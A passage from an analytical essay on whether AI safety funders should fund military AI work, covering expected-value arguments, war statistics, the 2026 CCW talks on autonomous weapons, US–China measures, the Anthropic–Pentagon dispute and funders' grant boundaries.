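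One response is to suppose that there is a limit to how good the future can be. Beyond some point, a larger civilisation would add hardly any value, so a sufficiently small chance of even the best possible future could not justify a large sacrifice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, finds this view less helpful than it looks, because there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get. The view might therefore imply that even a minute chance of a vast, miserable future outweighs everything good.

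Another answer is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. They put that at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, and few people consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

But the chance that a particular grant prevents extinction may be tiny even when the risk itself is not. A funder can partly avoid this problem by judging the field as a whole. If ten years of work by thousands of researchers lowered the risk from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation, even though nobody could show that any single project made the difference. Much military work has the same problem. A meeting between American and Chinese officers has only a small chance of preventing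 a war, and nobody would ever know if it had.

People who distrust small probabilities have reason to favour projects with visible results, such as taking a school off a target list, over both AI alignment research and most work on escalation. The same reasoning also favours malaria treatment, so it does little to show that military AI belongs in an AI safety portfolio.

### Moral uncertainty

Some people think that the welfare of existing people matters a great deal but that creating a happy person has no value in itself. Others think a million deaths in an unjust war are worse than a million accidental deaths. A funder unsure which view is right might expect this uncertainty to weaken the case for focusing only on extinction.

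If the funder averages the moral theories, weighting each by their confidence in it, the theory with the largest numbers will determine the result almost regardless of how little they believe it. Suppose they are only 1 per cent confident in a theory that counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Removing a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction would still be worth 10^16 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 100 billion lives, which is two million times the expected deaths from the war. This result depends on converting value under one moral theory into value under another, and *Beyond Existential Risk* acknowledges that there is no agreed way to do that. A cautious funder might instead let each theory guide some of the spending.

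The essay also objects to maxipok on behalf of people who do care most about the distant future. Humanity might survive and still have a future much worse than it could have been, so the effect of an action has two parts:

change in expected value = (change in chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without the action) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action × change in that future's value)

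In the essay's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent worse through authoritarian control. If the original future is worth 1, the expected change in value is (0.01 × 1) + (1 × −0.05) = −0.04. Under Maxipok, the world government is the right choice despite this expected loss.

For long-term funders who accept this, the danger that autonomous weapons could keep a dictator in power matters even if the regime is not an existential catastrophe. But that danger is little reason to fund a project that would stop software from mistaking clinics for barracks.

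### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they don't think governments can justify this by appealing to the distant future. Taken seriously, that appeal would require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept such sacrifices. So they use the kind of analysis that US agencies apply to road safety.

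The analysis starts with what people will pay to slightly reduce their chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is about the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years. The benefits exceed the costs even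 without counting people in other countries or future generations.

Their list includes work on military AI, and they mention a recommendation that governments keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications and try to make this an international norm. They also argue that the measures against pandemics would be worth the money even if they only prevented outbreaks about as damaging as COVID-19. Preventing smaller disasters is a legitimate benefit in this kind of analysis, and a government that ignored it would undervalue its own programmes.

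The same figures are less favourable when a donor gives equal weight to every living person. Cutting the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, so the full package costs $80,000 per life. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, it costs $16,000. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000. However, the AI part of the package could be much cheaper per life. It would cost up to $10 billion, and if it cut the risk by 0.1 points on its own, it would save lives for at most $2,000 each.

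A donor who rejects military AI projects because they save too few living people should apply the same test to everything else. If a project on targeting errors fails that test, some AI safety research might also fail it when compared with bed nets. A donor who still funds that research must be counting future generations too, or must believe the research is unusually effective.

### The largest wars

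The war in the 160-to-1 example kills one million people, but some wars are much larger. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Their figures imply that that war caused nearly five times as many battle deaths as the 38 later interstate wars in the dataset combined.

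A similar pattern appears within single years. *UCDP* (2026), an update from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025. One of them, the war between Russia and Ukraine, accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths.

The sizes of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that the sizes of larger wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. Wars that exceed a given size are therefore about 3.4 times as common as wars that exceed ten times that size. Since the larger wars kill ten times as many people, each tenfold range of sizes adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it.

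With an exponent below 2, this sum does not converge to a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found the same pattern in 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They pointed out that the true average must still be finite, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Most of the expected deaths come from wars near the upper limit, wherever that is, and very few such wars have occurred.

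If the pattern since 1823 continues, Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. To see how much it matters which wars we consider, suppose that military AI raises that chance by a tenth, to 47.3 per cent. Or suppose that it adds 24,460 deaths a year for a century, a tenth of the 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. Both increases are illustrative, and 2025 was an unusually deadly year.

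| Harm from military AI over a century | Expected deaths | Ratio if extinction risk is 0.1% | Ratio if extinction risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of one million deaths | 50,000 | 160 to 1 | 16,000 to 1 |
| A tenth more chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War | About 715,000 | 11 to 1 | About 1,100 to 1 |
| A tenth more deaths than in 2025, every year | About 2.4 million | About 3 to 1 | About 330 to 1 |

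If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the gap is small enough for an ordinary difference in tractability to close it. If the risk is 10 per cent, as Ord estimates, a military project would need to be hundreds of times as effective. People who disagree about whether to include military AI may therefore disagree mainly about how likely AI is to cause extinction, even if they describe the question as one about war.

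The model has serious limits. Clauset had data on only 95 wars, and just 51 were large enough for the power law. The relative peace since 1945 could reflect a real change, such as the effect of nuclear deterrence, but he calculates that the peace would have to last about another century before anyone could statistically distinguish it from luck.

Estimates for wars larger than any in history are even less reliable. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a power law to calculate that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War, and about a 1 per cent chance of being more intense than any international war in the past two centuries. The EA Forum post *How bad could a war get?* reports that his figures also imply a 3 in 10,000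 chance that any given war kills eight billion people. At the historical rate of one new war every two years, this implies about a 1.2 per cent chance of extinction through war by 2100.

That figure deserves little confidence. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, criticises Braumoeller for extending his power law two or three orders of magnitude beyond the data. The EA Forum post adds that other distributions fit the data about as well but give different odds for the largest wars. Fighting might also stop long before everyone was dead, because governments would collapse or run out of soldiers. The post still finds no technological reason why a war couldn't kill everyone, given nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and military AI.

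The statistics are much better evidence about wars that kill tens of millions. They suggest that a funder who includes mass-casualty harms should usually worry more about a major war than about a series of mistaken strikes. Clauset and colleagues also find that wars become large mainly because fighting intensifies after they start, so work to contain a war could matter as much as work to prevent one. Much of that work would also reduce existential risk.

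### Duties that do not depend on totals

Other reasons to act on military AI don't depend on the number of lives at stake. They apply much more to some people and organisations than to others.

People usually have a special responsibility for harm their own work helps cause. If a company's software helps an army hit a clinic, the company has a duty to find out why and fix the fault, even if a donor with no connection to the attack could do more good elsewhere. The company can't meet that duty by funding research on extinction risk, just as a chemical company can't make up for poisoning a river by funding a cancer hospital.

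This duty falls mainly on developers and the armies that use their products, but also on researchers who built or adapted part of the system. A researcher who published a general method that an army later adopted has a weaker duty, perhaps only to warn users where the method fails. A foundation has no special responsibility unless it paid for the technology or profits from it, for example by owning shares in the company. The safety team at a company that sells to armed forces therefore can't leave out military harms merely because extinction would be worse, though an independent fund might be able to. If the company is also building systems that could cause extinction, it is responsible for that risk too.

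The claims of identifiable victims raise a different problem. Suppose one project would take a school with 120 children off tomorrow's target list, and another would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. The second saves 8,000 lives in expectation. But the children face almost certain death, while the second project would improve everyone else's chance of survival by only one in a million. Thorstad notes that some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people. Someone who compares individual claims one by one would save the children, because nobody else has a claim nearly as strong.

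Defenders of the project to reduce extinction risk can answer that its beneficiaries would also be real people. If extinction happened, each of the eight billion victims would lose as much as each child. The children's claim also seems strong partly because we can picture them, but victims we can't name matter just as much. This reply is convincing for decisions about long-term research, but less so in an emergency, when someone can save particular people and chooses not to.

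Few military AI grants involve that kind of emergency. A study of automation bias may save people in a future war, but nobody can say who they are, so their claim to help seems similar to that of people at risk from advanced AI. The duty to identifiable victims applies to anyone who learns of a specific danger and can easily act on it. A developer or researcher who notices a school in a targeting database should report it, even if they usually work on something else. A funder approached for urgent help might have a similar duty, but it has no general obligation to run a military programme.

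Funders, researchers and developers all have a duty not to be complicit, which means not knowingly helping someone else do wrong. How much the duty demands depends on what they know and how closely their work contributes to the wrong. Someone who adjusts a classifier for an army that they know is attacking civilians is complicit, but someone who publishes a general technique for detecting unusual images probably isn't, even if the same army uses it.

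A developer may object that if it refuses a contract, a less careful competitor will take it. If so, refusing may save no one, and staying involved may let the company insist on better safeguards. But this doesn't make it acceptable to help with attacks the company knows to be unlawful. The duty to refuse has less force when a use is lawful and people reasonably disagree about whether it is right. For example, many think it wrong to supply any weapon that kills without human approval, while others think it wrong to deny such weapons to a country defending itself.

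Avoiding complicity doesn't require anyone to spend money on protecting civilians. A fund that supports only research on extinction risk can avoid complicity by asking applicants who is likely to use their work and turning down certain projects. It would need to be especially careful with research that makes AI systems more reliable, since an army could use the results to attack more targets. If the fund knew that a grant would help an army carry out unlawful strikes, it should turn the project down even if the research might slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

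## What treaties, agreements and company limits can achieve

A funder who decides military AI matters still has to ask whether anyone can change how armies use it. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The United States and China have made a few commitments to each other about AI, and one AI company has refused to let the Pentagon use its models in certain ways. These efforts mostly concern nuclear launch and weapons that attack without human approval. They do much less to limit software that proposes targets to officers, which is the kind of military AI most closely linked to civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran.

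### Rules that any state can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, five so far, and each binds only the states that join it. One banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

The parties decide by consensus. *Killerroboter* (2026), a report by the Swiss weekly WOZ, explains that this lets a single state block any agreement. Negotiators therefore often weaken a text until nobody objects, even when a very large majority supports a stronger one.

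In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, the experts agreed that armies should keep lethal autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit where, for how long and against what the weapons operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They also agreed that armies should guard against biased data and automation bias, and that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine.

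The experts defined these weapons in much the usual way, but excluded any attack in which the person planning or carrying it out chooses the specific target and time. The definition therefore doesn't cover a strike on a building that the Gospel proposes and an officer approves, or a strike like the one on the Minab school. A treaty based on this text could affect drone swarms but would do almost nothing about decision-support systems.

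Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how useful the text was. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made, but thought it a good enough basis for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had broad support but did not appear in the final report.

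### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. A comparison by 日本時事新聞 shows that their proposals differed widely.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
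| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could put a non-binding text into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A rule that the states with the largest armies follow voluntarily could save more lives than a treaty they refuse to sign, but they could drop it whenever it became inconvenient.

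American policy on a binding treaty for autonomous weapons has changed little. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) describes the United States rejecting a binding agreement before the previous review conference. Breaking Defense (2023) explained that the United States feared a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in countries that obeyed it. In 2024 the United States was still promoting its own Political Declaration, a voluntary list of ten measures for all military AI. Presidents from both parties have taken this position, so campaigners can't count on an election to change it.

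Russia wanted to change the conference's rules of procedure so that observers such as the EU could not speak, and the parties never adopted an agenda. From Tuesday they discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public.

By the middle of the week, a large majority was on the record, with 98 states in favor according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, so the number firmly committed to a treaty may be smaller.

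Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how that majority lost. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its key passages were all in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still included the word "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the references had been removed.

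The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will meet for ten days in 2027, first in March, then in August and September, and for another ten days in 2028. Their 2028 report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

### Who blocked the treaty?

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but attributes the final refusal to Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Jurist also names both countries, reporting that the United States wanted voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reposts a news summary that names only the United States, "among others".

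Israel's part is less clear. Events in Focus (2026) lists it with Russia, the United States, India, Australia and South Korea as countries that had consistently blocked treaty negotiations. On 29 October it voted against a UN resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating. But Løvold's account of the last night does not mention Israel. Under consensus, a state that dislikes a text can stay quiet while others object, so Israel may not have needed to act.

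The official document records that the parties failed to adopt an agenda, rules of procedure or part of the final declaration, but not who objected or why. The main sessions were closed, so the public has to rely on accounts from delegates, many of whom wanted a treaty.

Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, an instrument with "no clear content and no settled legal status". That is fair to Russia but somewhat overstated for the United States, which had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and a five-year schedule and got neither. The instrument also has some content, since it must spell out which rules of war apply to these weapons and how to implement them. Previously the experts only had to list elements for such a text, and now they have to write it.

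The Swiss foreign ministry called this compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Reto Wollenmann, an adviser to the ministry, had shown other delegates a similar compromise on the first evening, which would open the way to negotiations and postpone the decision on whether the result will be binding. He told WOZ that these talks are among the last on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still work together.

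A binding protocol in 2028 now looks unlikely. The experts must adopt their report by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block a recommendation it dislikes. A useful non-binding text is more plausible, and a funder could improve it fairly cheaply by paying engineers to advise small delegations on questions such as how an army would test whether a weapon is predictable.

### A treaty without the objectors

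Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They would easily have the votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The October resolution passed in committee by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

The CCW itself offers another route. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference on a new protocol and invite every state to it (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is one more than the minimum, but some of them might not want to bypass the United States and Russia. The conference would also have to agree on how to make decisions.

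States have negotiated outside the CCW before. In 1997, a group of states frustrated by its weak rules on landmines agreed a separate ban on anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined, and the treaty made these mines much less acceptable, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states later withdrew because they feared a Russian attack. Threatened countries may find autonomous weapons even harder to give up, since drones have become central to Ukraine's defence.

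Choosing a forum therefore means weighing the chance of a treaty against the number of weapons it would cover. Suppose a protocol agreed by consensus has a 4 per cent chance of success and would cover all the world's autonomous weapons, while a treaty made elsewhere has a 50 per cent chance but would cover only 10 per cent of them.

expected coverage by consensus = 0.04 × 100% = 4%

expected coverage elsewhere = 0.5 × 10% = 5%

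These numbers are invented, and the first case is optimistic, because states could approve a protocol and never join it. They illustrate how a treaty could still be useful without the major powers. Such a treaty could discourage exports and influence armies that have not yet bought these weapons, and it might make a massacre by a small state or an armed group less likely. But it would do little about war between nuclear powers, the danger that matters most to a funder concerned with existential risk. The claim that success would set a precedent for governing advanced AI is also weaker if the leading AI countries stay out.

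### Rules for rivals who don't trust each other

Because of this problem, Ruhl advises funding confidence-building measures rather than a ban. A measure between two rivals needs only their agreement, and they may want it even if both intend to keep their weapons, because neither wants to start a war by accident.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks against each other's ships. Neither side gave up any weapons. Founders Pledge has supported work on a modern equivalent, an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

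In 2023 CNAS invited officials, officers, AI researchers and other experts to a workshop to criticise a draft. Some of the ideas involved sharing information through a hotline, warnings before sending autonomous systems into disputed waters, and reports on accidents and near misses. Under others, a state could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, make them signal how autonomous they are, or promise that armed ones will "shoot second", firing only if fired on.

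The draft covered all uncrewed systems, including drones flown by human pilots. Only software separates a piloted drone from an autonomous one, and an opponent can't check software from a distance. This is a strong practical argument for rules about behaviour. The Chinese navy can see whether an American drone boat has come too close to one of its ships. To confirm that the boat obeys a ban on autonomy, it would have to inspect the code, which the US Navy could change the next day.

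The CNAS draft also identifies a gap that officials could probably close. The United States and China signed understandings in 2014 and 2015 on encounters between their forces. The 2014 text defines "military vessel" by referring to two other agreements, and this definition seems to leave out uncrewed vessels. A small team of lawyers could write an amendment, and the two governments could agree to it despite their many other disagreements.

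Participants then played through a crisis set in 2030, in which China holds live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Groups imagined how events would unfold with different measures already in place. The exercise was meant to find weaknesses in the proposals, so it is not evidence that they would prevent a war. One participant remarked that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it. If that is even roughly true, the subject had been extremely neglected.

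Confidence-building measures can't stop a government that wants to fight, and a hotline helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that promises not to shoot first must accept losing a drone before it fires back, and its opponent can't verify the promise before a crisis. Campaigners for a ban may also worry that rules on how to use autonomous weapons will make them seem legitimate. Rules that keep drones away from warships don't protect civilians in a city under attack.

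### What the United States and China have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge points out that the same position entered US law a few weeks later. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it has no inspection system. Like other states' promises to keep humans in control, it also does little about false warnings or rushed decisions.

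Talks in 2026 had a broader scope but produced little detail. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel sounds similar to the hotline in the CNAS proposals, and its usefulness will depend on which incidents it covers and whether military officers can use it.

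Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

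Bessent's version could cover decision-support systems, which the CCW text leaves out. But humans were already involved in the strikes in Gaza and Iran, so an army could keep a promise of human involvement while its officers spent 20 seconds on each target. A useful agreement would have to specify what the human must know and do before approving an attack.

### Did unofficial talks make a difference?

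Founders Pledge says it is proud to have funded Track II dialogues on AI between Americans and Chinese that "preceded" the Biden–Xi statement. In Track II dialogues, academics, former officials and other experts meet without formally representing their governments. Founders Pledge also makes the stronger claim that the commitment was "the product of years of patient, often boring work".

The dialogues came before the statement and could have helped bring it about, but there are other plausible causes. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear strategy that a human would stay in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, so the main change in 2024 was that China agreed to say something similar. Officials from both governments had also discussed AI in Geneva that May. The two governments might well have made the statement without any private funding.

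There is some reason to think Track II dialogues can influence what governments agree to. At the CNAS workshop, people who had just taken part in one told serving American officials what they thought China would and would not accept. Unofficial talks can pass on that kind of information when governments are barely speaking. The evidence would be stronger if an official credited the dialogues, or if wording in the leaders' statement had first appeared in a Track II paper. A funder could make such evidence easier to find by asking grantees to keep dated drafts and by interviewing officials afterwards.

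Even a small contribution from the dialogues might be worth funding. If they made the statement 5 percentage points more likely, and the statement lowered the chance of a nuclear war with a billion deaths by 1 in 100,000, then the dialogues lowered that chance by 1 in 2 million, saving 500 lives in expectation. But both inputs are guesses, and the benefit could be close to zero if the statement only described what both governments already intended.

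### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can act faster than a treaty conference because it can refuse a sale without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic accepted a wide range of military work but refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States.

After months of negotiation failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation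 cost it billions of dollars in business.

The Pentagon's main argument is that private companies should not dictate how the US military conducts operations. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, and courts can rule that it broke the law, but neither has the same power over a company's terms of use. Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and the same objection could apply to a company that sets stricter limits than the government does. The word "lawful" also imposes limits, since it includes the laws of war.

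The Pentagon also has a practical argument. An army that builds its plans around a model needs to know the model will work in battle, including in situations nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. Commanders can't be sure of that if the supplier can add or reinterpret restrictions later.

Anthropic replies that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own. It knows its models better than any customer, and most people would expect an aircraft maker to speak up if an air force wanted to fly its planes beyond their tested limits. Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights. Companies also normally choose what to sell, and if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from someone else without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

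In August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports her view that the government can't punish critics simply by invoking national security. One weakness in the Pentagon's case was that the government had kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

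On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge to the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

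Both rulings can stand because they concern designations under different laws. Together they allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but it could not use the orders Lin had blocked to cut the company off from other agencies or from contractors' civilian business. The courts disagree, however, about the government's motive. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost.

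Katsas's worry applies more to limits trained into a model, which might refuse a task at a bad moment, than to limits written in a contract. A contract clause can't make software shut down, although a supplier might withdraw access if the army broke the clause. The two sides could have reduced this danger by keeping the limits in the contract and agreeing on what would happen in a dispute, such as keeping the model available for a period while lawyers argue. That would not answer the Pentagon's objection to a private company having any say.

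### What rival companies accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it in late February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. According to the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly also accepted lawful use as the standard. A year earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

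OpenAI's limit looks similar to Anthropic's but is much easier for the Pentagon to accept, because it refers to US policy, which doesn't require a human in the loop and which the Pentagon can rewrite. The limit therefore adds little to that policy, except perhaps a way for OpenAI to object if the Pentagon breaks its own rules.

The main weakness of any single company's refusal is that armies can find substitutes. If several suppliers can do a job about as well and one refuses, the army loses some time and perhaps some quality. Armies can also download open models, whose developers have no practical way to enforce a ban on military use. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles needs only small, specialised software, which a defence company can write without help from a leading AI lab.

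### What the limits changed

Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign shows how narrow Anthropic's limits are. The model reportedly helped to suggest targets, and humans approved the strikes, so this use fell outside the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's terms therefore allowed a use connected with thousands of strikes. They ruled out another use, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had ever used a general-purpose model for it. The limits probably did very little to prevent the civilian deaths of 2026.

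Company limits could matter more later. If directing thousands of drones at once turns out to need the most capable models, the few companies that make those models will have real power over whether a small group can run a large swarm. A limit shared by those companies would then be far more effective than one company's refusal. The dispute with the Pentagon has also made the subject prominent in American politics, which may help legislators who want to require human control by law. But companies have seen that refusing can hurt them, and some may accept the Pentagon's terms without argument.

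Philanthropic funders can pay for evidence that affects a company's terms, though they can't set those terms themselves. The disagreement over reliability is partly factual, so independent tests of how often a model misidentifies targets, or changes its recommendation when asked the same question twice, would help a company justify a limit or show the Pentagon that a limit is unnecessary.

Companies could also set conditions on decision support. They could require armies to record how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one, or forbid them to let a model nominate targets from records that nobody has rechecked for years. The Pentagon would probably object for the same reasons as before. But these conditions would interfere less with its operations than a ban on a type of weapon, and they would apply to the systems it already uses to choose targets.

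## How funders draw the boundary and how a portfolio could be divided

Few AI safety funders have a rule specifically about military AI. Most ask whether a project would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, which includes work on nuclear escalation but excludes most work on mistaken air strikes. Their published grants follow the same pattern. A funder who wants to fund more than this has to decide how much money to set aside and who should choose the projects. A simple formula can help set the amount, but the result depends heavily on the funder's assumptions.

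### What the rules cover

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, ran an open call for AI governance projects until 25 January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* listed six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies, and excluded governance work "that doesn't have likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Neither the subjects nor the exclusions mention armed forces, so a military project could qualify, but only through its link to global catastrophic risk.

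That link can be fairly loose. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an older essay that Open Philanthropy published before changing its name, defines transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even narrow software could meet that standard if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of nuclear command and it caused a large war by mistake. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work on immediate problems, by people with no interest in transformative AI, if the work had a decent chance of making transformative AI turn out well. By that reasoning, a study of why air-defence crews over-trust software could get a grant. Funding a tool that finds schools on target lists would need a further argument, such as that armies would later check more powerful systems in the same way.

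EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors in effective altruism, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund mainly aims to reduce global catastrophic risks through technical safety and governance work. It expects to spend a small minority of its grants on other questions about advanced AI, such as digital sentience, but its examples don't include deaths in war. For now it will support nuclear work only if it involves both nuclear weapons and AI, because it sees fewer opportunities in the rest of the nuclear field and its staff have limited expertise there. These reasons are practical and could change if the fund hired a nuclear specialist.

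The Future of Life Institute sets different rules for different programmes, so it can work on a harm that a particular programme excludes. It has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and an Open Philanthropy page on the institute's 2015 grant round lists controlling such weapons among the research topics. It has also funded studies of how nuclear war would affect food supplies, listed in its *Nuclear War Research*. But on the page for its fellowship in AI existential safety, the institute calls work on non-existential catastrophes valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship", unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

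Two other large funders are less explicit about where they draw the boundary. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant-seekers and donors, describes Longview Philanthropy as mainly an adviser to donors who give at least $1 million a year, so its boundary probably varies with the client. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, gives mostly to projects that reduce existential risk from AI. Tallinn's priorities include certifying data centres, liability laws and off-switches, none of which is specific to armed forces. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86 per cent of the fund's $34 million in 2025 under AI and 7 per cent under biology, which leaves about $2.4 million for everything else. Its author sorted 89 organisations by looking at their websites, so the AI share could include some military work.

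Founders Pledge has the widest scope of these funders, since its catastrophic risks fund explicitly includes autonomous weapons alongside transformative AI. But it steers donors towards strategic risks rather than humanitarian ones. A charity that helps armies avoid bombing clinics would have difficulty qualifying under any of these funders' rules.

### What the grants paid for

CNAS, the think tank that drafted the incidents agreement for drones, has received several grants that show how funders apply their rules.

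| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | A working group on military AI |
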